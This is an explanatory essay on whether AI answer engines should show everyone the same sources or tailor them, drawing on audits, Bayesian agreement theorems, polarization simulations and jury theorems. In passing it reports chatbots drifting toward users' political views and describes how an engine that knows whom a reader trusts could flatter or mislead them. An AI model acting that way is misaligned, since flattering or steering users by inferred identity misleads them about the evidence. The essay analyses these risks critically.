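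Whether AI answers leave people with less information in common could therefore depend on personalization. Rosen-Birch's other objection is that chatbots tend to agree with their users, but the effect looks small so far. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary audit with 160 ChatGPT users by a Princeton University research centre, found that turning memory on moved answers towards the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation without substantially changing the sources. That shift is probably much smaller than the gap between the users' own views, which supports the direction of Burn-Murdoch's claim, though the audit measured answers and not beliefs.

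Whether people's opinions converge also depends on what the chatbot replaces. Luettgau and colleagues found that researching an issue with a chatbot shifted political opinions about as much as researching it with a search engine. But Kotran's claim is about people who ask a chatbot instead of scrolling through a social media feed, and none of these experiments made that comparison.

### The missing experiment

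To find out how tailored sources affect people, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to an engine that uses the same pool of sources for everyone and others to one that picks sources for each person. They would have to keep everything else the same, including the model and its instructions. Sharma and colleagues came closest, but they changed the instructions along with the documents and did not test what people knew.

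Two more recent experiments varied other things. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) had 240 people discuss an investment decision with an AI. It separately varied whether the AI adapted its style to the person and whether the AI framed its arguments around the person's situation, but kept the underlying evidence the same. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared personalized and unpersonalized models over repeated conversations and found differences in how receptive people were to advice. Those conversations were about relationships, where there are few facts for people to have in common.

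A good study would tailor sources and style independently, whereas Proma and colleagues changed the two together. It would also have to run for weeks, because an engine learns about its users gradually.

The experiment would need to measure shared knowledge as well as accuracy. Suppose everyone in a town knows six of ten facts about a local vote. If they all know the same six, any two residents have six facts in common. If each knows a random six, two residents share 3.6 on average. If half the town knows facts 1 to 6 and the other half knows facts 5 to 10, two people from opposite halves share only two. The town would average six in all three cases on an ordinary knowledge test, like the ones in the trials of chatbots against search, so researchers would also have to compare people in pairs, within and across political groups.

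Ash, Galletta and Opocher have already run half of such an experiment. In the weeks around the November 2024 referendums, they gave California voters BallotBot, a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide. Compared with a conventional digital guide, it improved voters' answers to in-depth questions and reduced overconfidence. The other half would test a second bot that chose different sources for each voter.

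## What are the arguments for showing everyone the same sources?

No experiment has yet isolated how tailored sources affect what people know in common, so the case against tailoring rests mostly on political theory and the theory of knowledge. Four arguments favour a common evidence base, a set of sources that everyone who asks a given question can expect to see. Users' full lists could still differ. For example, an engine could give everyone the same five pages on whether a vaccine is safe and then add one from the user's local health service.

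### Citizens need some facts in common

The best-known argument comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Republic.com* (2001) and its update, *#Republic* (2018). Sunstein argues that free expression in a large, mixed society requires not only the absence of censorship but also that people come across material they would not have chosen and that most citizens share a range of experiences. He worries about people filtering their own news and about companies filtering it for them based on what they know about each person.

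His argument extends to answer engines. People in a democracy have to deal with common problems together, and they can't do that well unless they share some topics and facts. An engine that picks different sources for each person reduces what they share, so on public questions it should give everyone mostly the same sources.

Sunstein's article *Democracy and the Internet* (2001) gives three reasons to value shared experiences. People enjoy many things more when others are following them too. Shared experiences also give strangers something to talk about, which Sunstein calls "social glue". And people who would otherwise seem foreign to one another can come to see each other as fellow citizens, as when millions hear about a disaster at once and send money.

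But newspapers never gave everyone the same facts, and some people never read one. In *Shaking Hands*, a reply to Sunstein, Schudson adds that common experience comes mostly from daily life, such as school, holidays and illness, and only modestly from the media. He argues that a century ago Democrats could much more easily isolate themselves from Republicans, and Protestants from Catholics. Chander, in *Whose Republic?*, objects that the experiences Sunstein wants people to share are mainly those of the majority.

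Sunstein grants the point about newspapers but replies that personalization differs from them in degree, if not in kind. A stronger reply is that newspapers split the public into a few large groups, and anyone could see what each group was reading. Everyone who bought a particular paper got the same pages, so a rival could quote them and anyone curious about the other side could buy its paper cheaply. An engine can produce a version for one person that nobody else can look up.

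Sunstein says his central claims are about ideals, so audits can't refute them. Experiments can help show whether tailored sources reduce what people have in common, though the one at The Washington Post measured only shared topics, not shared facts.

Unchosen material can also mislead people. Sunstein himself describes how Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, came to doubt that HIV causes AIDS after stumbling on a denialist website. That was the kind of unplanned encounter Sunstein recommends, so the quality of the common sources matters at least as much as their being common. Sunstein also calls some variety of topics and opinions highly desirable, so his argument supports a large overlap in sources on public questions but gives little reason for one on topics like robot vacuums.

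### Hidden selection makes reasonable people disagree

Ana and Ben ask an engine whether a claim is true, and both initially think it is 50% likely. The web has ten independent, equally strong pages on the question, six for the claim and four against. Each page in favour doubles the odds that the claim is true, and each page against halves them. The engine predicts that Ana would like the claim to be true and that Ben would not, and it shows each of them five pages.

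| Pages read | Odds for the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All ten (6 for, 4 against) | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Ana's five (4 for, 1 against) | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Ben's five (1 for, 4 against) | 1 to 8 | 11% |

Neither has reasoned badly from what the engine showed them. But if they discuss the claim, each will probably conclude that the other is foolish or dishonest. A random choice of five pages would give Ben one for the claim and four against it only once in 42 tries.

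Real tailoring is much milder, as far as anyone has measured it. Hagar's Republicans and Democrats differed by only about one swapped source in every four answers, but one swap can matter in a short list. Five pages that split three to two in favour give 67%, and replacing one of the three with a page against gives 33%. (An outlet's politics is only a rough guide to whether its article supports a particular claim, so these numbers don't translate directly into Hagar's.)

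People who disagree can normally learn something from the disagreement. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves a precise version of this. Suppose two people have the same prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities given the same information. Suppose also that their posteriors, the probabilities they hold after seeing their own evidence, are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Then their posteriors must be equal.

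The intuition, which Econlib (2015) quotes from the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, is that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows, so the two people don't have to exchange their evidence. *Agreeing to Disagree and Dilation* (Zhang, Liu and Seidenfeld, 2017) describes later work by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis that extended the result to people who reach common knowledge by telling each other their probabilities.

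The theorem needs strong conditions, and not all of them are obvious from its wording. According to Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014), Aumann's proof also assumes common knowledge of four further things:

- which prior the two people share
- that each of them updates on evidence by the standard rule of probability
- that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it
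- that each updates only on true information

Lederman shows that people who share a prior can still knowingly disagree if any one of these assumptions is relaxed. Zhang and colleagues add that the theorem needs common knowledge of the information sets behind the probabilities, so each person must know what the other could have seen.

An undisclosed selection rule removes that last condition. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben know that there are ten pages, that the engine shows everyone four pages from their supposed side and one from the other whenever it can, and which side it assigned to each of them. From her list, Ana can now conclude only that at least four pages favour the claim and at least one opposes it. If a page doubles the odds, it is twice as likely to favour the claim when the claim is true as when it is false. Such a pool therefore has a 96% chance of arising if the claim is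 true and a 44% chance if it is false, so Ana should move to 69% instead of 89%. By the same reasoning, Ben should be at 31%.

When they tell each other these numbers, Ana learns that at least four pages must oppose the claim as well. So the pool has four, five or six pages in favour, a range that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and they both settle on 50%. Without the rule, Ana hears "11%" and can't tell whether Ben has seen strong evidence, received a slanted selection or made a mistake.

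Engines could therefore publish their selection rules and keep tailoring sources. In the example, Ana and Ben would then agree on 50%, although the full set of pages supports 80%. Knowing the rules would lead them to discount the pages they saw, but they still wouldn't know what was in the pages they missed.

Readers may not allow for how their sources were selected. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports experiments in which people received a selected set of signals and had enough information to correct for the selection, but a substantial fraction considered only the signals they saw. *Learning from Shared News* (Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti, 2023) presents a theoretical model in which people know their friends share news selectively and update their beliefs perfectly. They can still end up with opposite beliefs if they misjudge the selection even slightly and the information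 they get is of low enough quality. In the model, news aggregators can reduce this kind of polarization.

Common sources would not guarantee agreement, however. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) simulated communities of 2 to 20 scientists who choose between two actions. The scientists know that action A succeeds half the time and that action B is either slightly better or slightly worse. B is in fact better. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In each round, those who think B is better try it several times, and everyone sees all the results. When the scientists trusted all the results equally, every community reached a consensus, usually on B.

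The researchers then made each scientist doubt results from colleagues who held different beliefs. In one version, the listener's confidence that a reported result happened is 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − p), where d is the gap between the two scientists' beliefs, m sets how quickly trust falls as the gap grows, and p is how likely the listener thought the result was before hearing of it. If m is 2 and p is 0.75, a report from a colleague whose belief is 0.3 away raises the listener's confidence from 0.75 to 0.85. A report from anyone at least 0.5 away leaves it unchanged.

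With this kind of discounting, half of the simulated communities split permanently into a group that was nearly certain of B and a group that preferred A, even though everyone saw the same evidence. Another 40% agreed on B and 10% agreed on A, though the percentages depend on the settings. In one example, two scientists start with confidence in B of 0.6 and 0.3, and the first gets a good result with B. Their confidence rises to 0.88 and 0.45. Because the sceptic moves less, the gap widens, and the sceptic trusts the next result even less.

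The model shows that common evidence is not enough on its own, but it doesn't show that such evidence makes no difference. The scientists who stayed wrong had the right data and might have accepted it from someone they trusted. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking neutral parties to review the evidence in real disputes, such as the one among doctors over chronic Lyme disease. An answer engine could do this only if both sides trusted it, and they would have good reason not to if it secretly tailored its sources.

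### Mistakes come to light when many people see the same answer

When thousands of people get the same answer from the same pages, someone will probably know enough to spot an error, and the correction will help everyone. If sources are personalized, that person may never see the error. For example, an AI Overview drew on a satirical source and named Jake Paul the winner of a fight that had not happened. A boxing fan would have recognized the mistake, but may have received a version that didn't use that source.

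Suppose one reader in a thousand notices and reports a mistake, and the engine corrects the answer after the first report. If 5,000 people get the same wrong answer, the chance that nobody reports it is less than 1%. If the engine writes 100 versions for 50 readers each, a mistake in any one version has a 95% chance of going unreported.

The obvious objection is that an error in a common answer also reaches everyone. In the example, if each version has a one in ten chance of containing a mistake, the common answer misleads about 100 people on average and the 100 separate versions mislead about 490. The advantage comes entirely from the correction. If nobody could report mistakes, both arrangements would mislead 500 people on average, and the common answer would do it all at once. (The calculation assumes that mistakes in different versions are unrelated. If they all came from one bad page,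 readers of different versions could report the same problem.)

A common list is also a more attractive target for anyone who wants to mislead the public. In 1954, American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which claimed to investigate the health effects of smoking and, as O'Connor and Weatherall recount, selectively shared misleading results. An organization like that would gain far more from appearing on everyone's list than on a few people's. So a common list needs stricter checks on its sources than a tailored one does, as well as an easy way to report problems.

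People can also agree on a mistake and stop looking. In the simulations where scientists trusted all the data, some communities settled on the worse action. Once everyone preferred it, nobody tried the better one, so no new evidence could correct them. Variety is useful for this reason, and a common list can keep some of it by including the four pages against the claim along with the six in favour. If the common list were one-sided, it would be easier to criticize than a tailored one, but its readers would be no better informed.

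When an engine chooses pages to match a reader's opinions, agreement among those pages is poor evidence that the opinions are right. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), Nguyen imagines a person who picks advisers because they believe in the Paleo diet and then takes comfort from how unanimously they recommend it. A tailored engine creates the same problem, except that the engine picks the sources instead of the reader. Showing everyone the same sources has a milder version of this problem, because it makes agreement between readers less informative. Nguyen borrows an example from Wittgenstein about someone who reads several copies of the same newspaper and becomes surer of the headline with each copy. Ten friends who agree after reading the same four pages are in much the same position.

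Tailoring sources also tends to show mistakes to the people least likely to question them. Participants in Sharma and colleagues' experiment hardly noticed when a chatbot favored their views. If that holds for sources, far fewer than one reader in a thousand would report an error that supports what they already believe.

### Nobody should get weaker evidence because of a guess

The last argument is about fairness, and it would apply even if tailoring had no effect on public debate. Two people who ask the same factual question have an equal claim to the best available evidence, and a guess about someone's politics, education or trust in the media does not justify giving that person worse evidence.

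The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a related wrong, testimonial injustice, in which listeners give some speakers less credit than they deserve. Nguyen, summarizing Fricker, gives the example that being white or male raises a person's credibility. With answer engines, the unfairness would fall on the people asking questions rather than the speakers.

The evidence that engines do this is limited. In Hagar's experiment, a memory that the user distrusted the media made one model cite the misinformation article more often, though the model may sometimes have cited it to rebut it. Party labels had no detectable effect of this kind. So the worry has more support for people who have told an engine that they distrust the news than for people with a party label.

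An answer engine can also guess wrong about a user and show them sources picked for somebody else. Even when the guess is right, a person who distrusts the press deserves a good account of whether an election was fair.

Treating users equally can mean showing them different sources. The best page on sales tax for a buyer in Idaho is useless to one in Ohio, and the best source for a doctor may be a technical report that a patient can't understand. The principle therefore has to be that no user gets less accurate or less complete evidence than another, though they may get different pages that serve them equally well.

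Chander's objection is harder to answer, because somebody has to choose the common list, and the choice may suit some people better than others. Hagar's models leaned left even when they knew nothing about the user, so a conservative could reasonably say that a single list for everyone would be made for liberals. The best reply is that the engine should then correct the list for everyone. A liberal who asked the same question also got a lopsided set of sources, and personalization would leave that list uncorrected.

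### Missing voices and distrusted voices

How much a shared set of sources could help depends on why people's beliefs differ. Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear some relevant voices, perhaps by accident, while members of an echo chamber hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them. Pariser's filter bubble is a kind of epistemic bubble in which technology leaves out some voices.

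Ben is in a bubble. He never saw the five pages supporting the claim and has no reason to reject them, so showing them to him would probably change his mind. Nguyen thinks bubbles form easily and break easily, because exposure to the missing information is enough to break them. Showing everyone the same sources is a good remedy, and it has an advantage over telling Ben to look harder, since he doesn't know that anything is missing.

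An echo chamber is much harder to break, because its members already have an explanation for whatever outsiders tell them. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child trafficking ring in a pizza restaurant. A believer went there with a rifle, found no children and gave himself up. Users of the online forum that had spread the theory decided he was a paid actor. Showing such people a list of respected news sources could strengthen their beliefs, and those who disliked the list could move to another engine.

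O'Connor and Weatherall's divided scientists are closer to an echo chamber than to a bubble because they had all the data but did not believe the people it came from, although nobody had set out to discredit anyone. Audits that compare source lists can detect bubbles but not echo chambers, because they don't measure whether people trust the sources. Two people could see identical lists (a Jaccard index of 1) and still draw opposite conclusions because one of them thinks every outlet on the list is lying.

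Showing everyone the same sources might do more to prevent echo chambers than to undo them. Nguyen describes a teenager raised in one who judges each new source by beliefs learned at home, so checking more sources strengthens those beliefs. Nguyen argues that if the teenager had encountered a broad range of sources first, the group's worldview would probably have seemed wrong. If so, shared sources would help most on subjects where people have not yet learned whom to distrust, such as a new disease or a new candidate.

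Nguyen thinks people already in an echo chamber can leave it by coming to trust someone outside. Derek Black grew up in a neo-Nazi family and was a young star of white nationalist radio. At college, where almost everyone shunned Black, a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson began inviting Black to Shabbat dinners and was consistently kind. Black gradually came to trust Stevenson, left the movement, and spent years reading and listening to what the family had dismissed, including the mainstream press.

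## What are the arguments for tailoring sources to the user?

One argument for tailoring sources to the user is that people learn more from sources they trust. Derek Black, for example, came to trust the mainstream press because of a friend, and a list of reputable sources would probably have changed nothing. Three other arguments are that tailored sources can be more relevant, that people should have a choice in what they read, and that a community whose members read different sources is less likely to share the same mistakes.

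### The right page depends on the reader

A page is useful to someone only if it applies to their situation and they can understand it. People live in different places, read different languages and start with different amounts of knowledge, so the best page for one person is often wrong for another. An engine that shows everyone the same sources will give many people worse answers than it could.

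Venkatachary (2026) makes Google's case for tailoring in *Building Personal Intelligence*, arguing that people who search for "running shoes" usually want the brands and styles they prefer, not a list of bestsellers. If a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on their next trip, Gemini can look up the hotel booking and arrival time, check past reservations for the user's tastes, and add places the user has saved. Because someone's emails and photos often hold far more than the model can read at once, the system first picks out the pieces that seem relevant.

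That selection can go wrong. In one known error, which Venkatachary calls "tunnel vision", a user who likes coffee shops might ask for an itinerary for Australia and get one built around coffee shops.

A bigger problem is that Google's examples are about shopping, meals and travel, where a person's tastes help determine the right answer. Whether an election was fraudulent doesn't depend on who is asking. Google's system separates general questions from personal ones and answers the general ones without personal data, so its designers seem to accept that relevance doesn't justify tailoring every answer.

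Relevance is still a reason to tailor sources on contested facts. Someone deciding whether to get a vaccine needs their own country's guidance in a language they read, and most people can't follow a clinical trial report. An answer engine can explain the report, so differences in expertise are mainly a reason to tailor the explanation. But a reader who wants to check the answer has to open a citation, and a technical report won't help if they can't follow it. The engine could cite both the report and a plain account of it for everyone, without guessing anyone's education.

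### People believe outlets they trust

The trust argument is that a true claim should persuade more people if each of them gets it from an outlet they trust. People give more weight to reports from outlets they consider reliable, and they disagree about which outlets those are.

Suppose Ben thinks there is a 30% chance that his town's tap water is safe. He believes that one outlet gets such questions right 90% of the time and another 55% of the time. If the first outlet reports that the water is safe, Ben should raise his estimate to 79%, but if the second reports it, he should raise it to 34%.

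But the calculation comes out the same if the water is unsafe, because it depends only on Ben's trust. A false report from his favourite outlet would also move him to 79%. An engine that knows whom he believes could use that knowledge to flatter him, sell him something or mislead him. It could also mislead him by accident. In Hagar's experiment, a single stored sentence about a favourite publisher changed which outlets the models cited first.

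Defenders of tailoring can reply that the engine could first work out what the evidence supports, using the same sources for everyone, and then cite an outlet the reader trusts from among those that report it accurately. The bot that Proma and colleagues tested worked roughly in this order, because it had the right answer before it searched people's preferred outlets. But if no outlet that Ben trusts has reported the claim, the engine has to cite one he distrusts, since leaving the claim out would mislead him.

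*Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) surveys models of how beliefs spread between people. In three otherwise very different models, people who mostly trust those who resemble them end up in separate communities, much like O'Connor and Weatherall's divided scientists. Over the longer term, an engine that always cited a reader's favourite outlets could also help keep such communities apart.

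One of these models, "bounded confidence", also suggests how tailoring could help. In this model, people average their opinions with those of others but ignore any opinion too far from their own. Suppose someone holds an opinion of 2 on a ten-point scale and ignores anything more than 3 points away. A source at 8 has no effect. A source at 4 moves the person to 3, and a source at 6 is then close enough to count. An engine that kept choosing sources within range but different from the reader's current opinion could therefore move someone whom a standard list would not. If it kept choosing sources at 2, the reader's opinion would stay the same. The numbers are invented and the model is simple, so this example doesn't show how much a trusted outlet would change a real reader's mind.

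Remembering past answers could also help an engine correct its mistakes. Zollman describes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor in which false information spreads further than its correction, because only people who believed the falsehood take up the correction and pass it on. An engine that remembered giving someone a wrong answer could give that person the correction directly.

### People may choose whom to learn from

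Adults are entitled to decide whom they learn from, and most people would object if a newsagent handed every customer the same paper. Choosing sources in an answer engine seems similar to choosing a newspaper. If it is, an engine that gives everyone the same sources takes away a freedom that readers have long had.

Some controls that companies offer fit this description. Google's Preferred Sources lets users pick publishers by name, and its Personal Intelligence lets them decide which apps to connect, manage how Google uses their past chats and write their own instructions.

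However, users did not choose many of the preferences an engine attributes to them. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives an example in which Gemini sees hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and concludes that the user loves golf, when the user is there because their son plays. Venkatachary similarly describes someone who buys heavy metal tickets for a brother and then gets concert suggestions. The same kind of mistake would be more serious with news. For example, an engine might assume that someone who often opens articles from a partisan site supports its views, when that person is an opponent or a researcher.

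Google responds that users can correct the model. But they have to notice a wrong guess first, and Venkatachary admits that the system sometimes misses corrections. A user who says they don't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

A better reply is that people can reasonably agree to let someone guess on their behalf, as they do when they ask a librarian to suggest a book. But they can easily recognize and turn down the librarian's suggestion, while they may see no sign that an engine changed its sources because of a fact it remembered about them.

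Even an explicit choice of source doesn't extend to every topic. Someone who picks an outlet for its football coverage hasn't asked for its views on vaccines. Newspaper readers also know which paper they are reading, while an answer engine blends its sources into one answer. And giving everyone the same sources by default would not stop anyone from asking for others, as the Los Angeles voter did when she asked Claude for progressive groups. So the autonomy argument is strong when people request the sources but weak when an engine guesses which ones they want.

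### Variety protects a group from shared mistakes

If everyone relies on one source, a mistake in it misleads them all. If people use different sources, their mistakes can cancel out when they vote or pool their opinions. The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet formalized this idea in 1785.

Suppose 101 people vote on a factual yes-or-no question, and each follows a source that is right 60% of the time. If they all use the same source, the majority is right 60% of the time. If each uses a different source, and the sources make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

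This seemingly powerful argument for tailoring depends on how many separate sources the voters have between them. The table divides the 101 voters as evenly as possible into camps, each with its own source.

| Number of camps | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

When 101 voters split into two camps, each with its own source, the group does no better than with a single source. The camp of 51 always outvotes the camp of 50, so the majority is right exactly when the larger camp's source is right. Tailoring by political party would therefore bring almost none of the benefit. Run-to-run variation comes closer to meeting the conditions of Condorcet's argument, because it gives people different sources without sorting them into camps.

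Even random variation in sources can't create more evidence than exists. Suppose 101 voters ask a question that has only ten relevant pages, each independently right 60% of the time. If everyone gets the same five pages and believes what most of them say, each voter is right 68% of the time, and so is the majority. If each voter gets a random five, the majority almost always ends up with the view that most of the ten pages support, which is right 73% of the time (counting a tie as a coin toss). But an engine that read all ten pages and reported their majority view to everyone would make the majority right just as often, and each voter would be right 73% of the time instead of 68%.

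Variety can also do harm. If each source is right 40% of the time, perhaps because a false rumour has spread widely, the majority of 101 independent sources will be right only about 2% of the time.

Real sources are rarely independent, since news sites copy one another and cite the same studies. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that real voters notoriously violate Condorcet's assumption that they judge independently. They use more realistic assumptions to prove a more modest theorem, that large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, add that independence is in tension with competence. For example, people who all read the same good study become better informed, but if the study is wrong, they are all wrong.

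### When hearing less helps a group

The voters in Condorcet's jury theorem only interpret evidence that already exists. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied groups that have to produce their own evidence, and found that they sometimes do better when their members hear less from one another.

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) describes four medical researchers deciding between an old treatment and a new one that is in fact better. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each works on the treatment they think is better. Further work on the old treatment gives no evidence about the new one, so only the last two researchers learn anything. By bad luck, both get results that are one and a half times as likely if the new treatment is worse.

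If all four researchers share these results, their estimates fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody thinks the new treatment is better, so they all stop testing it, even though it is better. This bad luck has a 16% chance of happening. If the most confident researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been 0.56 and she would have run another trial.

Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes, 10,000 times each. In some groups, the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. In others, everyone saw all the results. The rings settled on the better treatment more often but took longer.

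Something similar happened in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and few studied it for the next 20 years. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won the 2005 Nobel Prize in medicine for showing that the idea was right.

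The benefit of hearing less is fragile. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's simulations under a wider range of conditions for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). Zollman had assumed that the better treatment works 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank as groups grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment but took 1,977 rounds on average, while the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average.

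Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that hearing less about one another's results helps researchers only when learning is hard because there are few of them, samples are small and the options are nearly equal. They also think it is better for some researchers to keep testing a theory that looks unpromising, or for the field to demand more data before it accepts or rejects one. Both remedies let everyone see all the results. In the 2025 survey, Zollman agrees that diversity matters little for easy problems, but cites several experiments in which groups of people searched better on hard problems when they had less information about one another's results.

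The model fits scientists better than most people who use an answer engine. Zollman's groups gain because someone who hasn't heard about discouraging results runs another trial. A person who asks whether a vaccine is safe doesn't usually run a trial, so giving that person different pages produces no new evidence. It might if the person is a scientist choosing what to study or a journalist choosing what to investigate.

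### When everyone uses the same algorithm

An engine that gave everyone the same sources would create something close to what researchers call "algorithmic monoculture", in which many people make decisions with the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where monoculture means planting a single crop, and one disease can destroy the whole harvest.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even without an unusual failure. In its model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an outside algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet the two people hired would be better on average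 if both firms used their own judgement.

The harm comes from the second hire. If the firms share a ranking, the second firm has to take the second-ranked candidate. If they rank separately and disagree about who is best, the second firm still gets its own first choice, who is better on average.

Raghavan has since partly defended monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) agree that several different algorithms beat a single one that is only as good as each of them, but argue that a single algorithm combining all their information can do as well or better. In their simulation of firms choosing among 1,000 candidates, the combined algorithm picked the best candidates, separate algorithms came close behind, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. They warn that combining all the information may be impractical.

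The hiring result applies only loosely to sources, because two firms can't hire the same person but any number of readers can believe the same fact. The result about combining information applies better. It matches the example of the ten pages, in which an engine that read all of them did as well as a crowd of people who had each read a different selection. A common answer would avoid most of the danger if it were based on many independent sources, but not if it were based on three pages from the same news agency.

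Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it discourages people from trying things. Suppose everyone chooses between two restaurants by their past ratings, and the better one starts with a run of bad evenings. If all diners see the same ratings, they may abandon it for good. If they belong to several groups with separate ratings, at least one group will probably keep going there. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups identify the better option more reliably. But they note that platforms such as Google deliberately show some lower-rated results to learn about them, and that small differences in taste can lead people to explore enough.

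Competition might also limit the harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. Hedden and Raghavan explain that firms that gain from independent information will seek it out. Readers have less reason to do so, since being right about whether an election was fair gives them no advantage over their neighbours.

### Who would choose the common sources?

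All the arguments for a common list assume that somebody picks good sources for it. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single algorithm could in theory produce any result we want, but no planner exists who can simply choose the right algorithm. Nobody can simply choose the right list of sources either.

Each of the obvious candidates for choosing one set of sources for everyone has a weakness. Companies have commercial interests, and Baidu's answer engine already favours Baidu's own sites. A government could leave out its critics. A panel of experts would be well placed to choose sources on vaccine safety but would have no special authority on whether to reform immigration laws, and the people who most need convincing may distrust the panel.

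Tailoring gives readers this power only when they name the sources they want. A company that picks sources separately for millions of people has at least as much influence as one that publishes a single list, and outsiders have a harder time seeing how it uses that influence. It could, for example, show a slanted selection only to undecided voters in one state. If everyone gets the same list, critics can read it and complain.

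No one has to choose one list for the whole public either, because several companies run answer engines. Miyazaki and Thompson found that these companies' models already rely on mostly different sources for the same election question. If each engine gave all its own users the same sources, people could still compare engines, and a bad choice by one company would mislead only its own users. In Condorcet's terms, if five equally popular engines were each right 60% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would have a 68% chance of being right, up from 60% if everyone got the same sources. The gain would be smaller if the engines relied on the same reporting, and it would vanish if one engine had more than half the users, because its sources would then decide the majority.

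## Which kinds of tailoring change the evidence a person sees?

Many arguments about tailoring lump together very different practices. An engine that uses people's politics to answer an election question gives them different evidence about the same thing, while one that uses their state to answer a tax question gives them evidence about different things. Three questions help to separate such cases: whether the users are really asking the same question, whether the evidence changes, and whether the users know about the tailoring.

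### Four kinds of tailoring

An engine fills in a missing fact when it adds a detail about the user's situation that the correct answer depends on. The buyers in Idaho and Ohio use the same words to ask different questions about sales tax, so their sources should differ. Users may not see the added detail, but they can usually work it out from the answer, for example if it mentions Idaho.

When an engine tailors sources to reading level or language, two users with the same question and the same correct answer get pages that differ in wording, length or difficulty. The evidence stays the same only if those pages report the same findings. German and English summaries of one drug trial can do that, but a leaflet that leaves out the side effects doesn't. Users are much less likely to notice a missing detail than a page's language, because they never see the harder page.

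A user states a preference by naming a publisher they want to see more or less of. An engine that follows this preference can show them different evidence for the same question, but they know why unless they have forgotten asking.

The remaining kind of tailoring matches sources to the user's inferred beliefs or identity when the correct answer depends on neither. It includes tailoring for a user who has typed "I am a Democrat" without asking for particular sources, since the engine still has to guess what a Democrat would like to read.

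| Kind of tailoring | Same question for both users? | Does the evidence change? | Does the user know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a missing fact | No | Yes, because the question differs | Often, if the answer names the fact |
| Fitting the level or language | Yes | It shouldn't, but it can | They notice the language, but rarely a missing detail |
| Following a stated preference | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless they have forgotten |
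| Matching an inferred belief or identity | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

An engine can use a personal fact to fill in something the question left out or to match sources to the user's beliefs. We can tell these apart by adding the fact to the question and checking whether the correct answer changes. The same fact can change the answer to one question but not another. A voter's party matters to "Can I vote in this primary?" in states where only party members can take part, but it has no bearing on "Was the last election fair?" A rule about which facts an engine may store would therefore not address the problem, which is how the engine uses them.

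Even tailoring to group identity is sometimes acceptable. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues note in *Personalization in Practice* that people from different cultures may want a chatbot to respect their food preferences, though recommendations based on demographic attributes can also amplify stereotypes.

### Same facts, different presentation

Answer engines could keep most of the benefits of tailoring without showing people different evidence if they gave everyone the same facts and varied only the presentation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this rule as a "factual floor", a set of core facts that every user gets when those facts are relevant, whatever the tone or vocabulary of the answer.

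A cardiologist and a patient who ask about the same drug need different wording and perhaps different pages, but both need to know about dangerous interactions. A simplified answer for the patient might leave out something important.

Yousefi and colleagues found the reverse in a similar case. They asked six models four questions about quitting smoking on behalf of 12 invented people, aged 16 to 68, who ranged from novices to experts. They counted how many of seven kinds of basic fact each answer contained, such as nicotine replacement, prescription drugs and withdrawal symptoms. Five of the six models gave experts fewer facts than novices. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 2.7 facts for experts and 4.2 for novices. In one pair of answers, it gave two of the seven to a lung specialist who secretly smoked and three to a 16-year-old novice.

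The models may have treated experts as already knowing the basics, but a doctor who has heard of a drug may never have considered taking it. The result is only suggestive, because the invented experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history, and software counted the facts by searching for set terms.

Telling the models to include the core facts for everyone narrowed the gap between experts and novices in three of the five models that had one. But it also halved the length of Grok 4.3's answers, which lost facts overall, from 6.1 to 5.5 on the questions that did not concern pregnancy.

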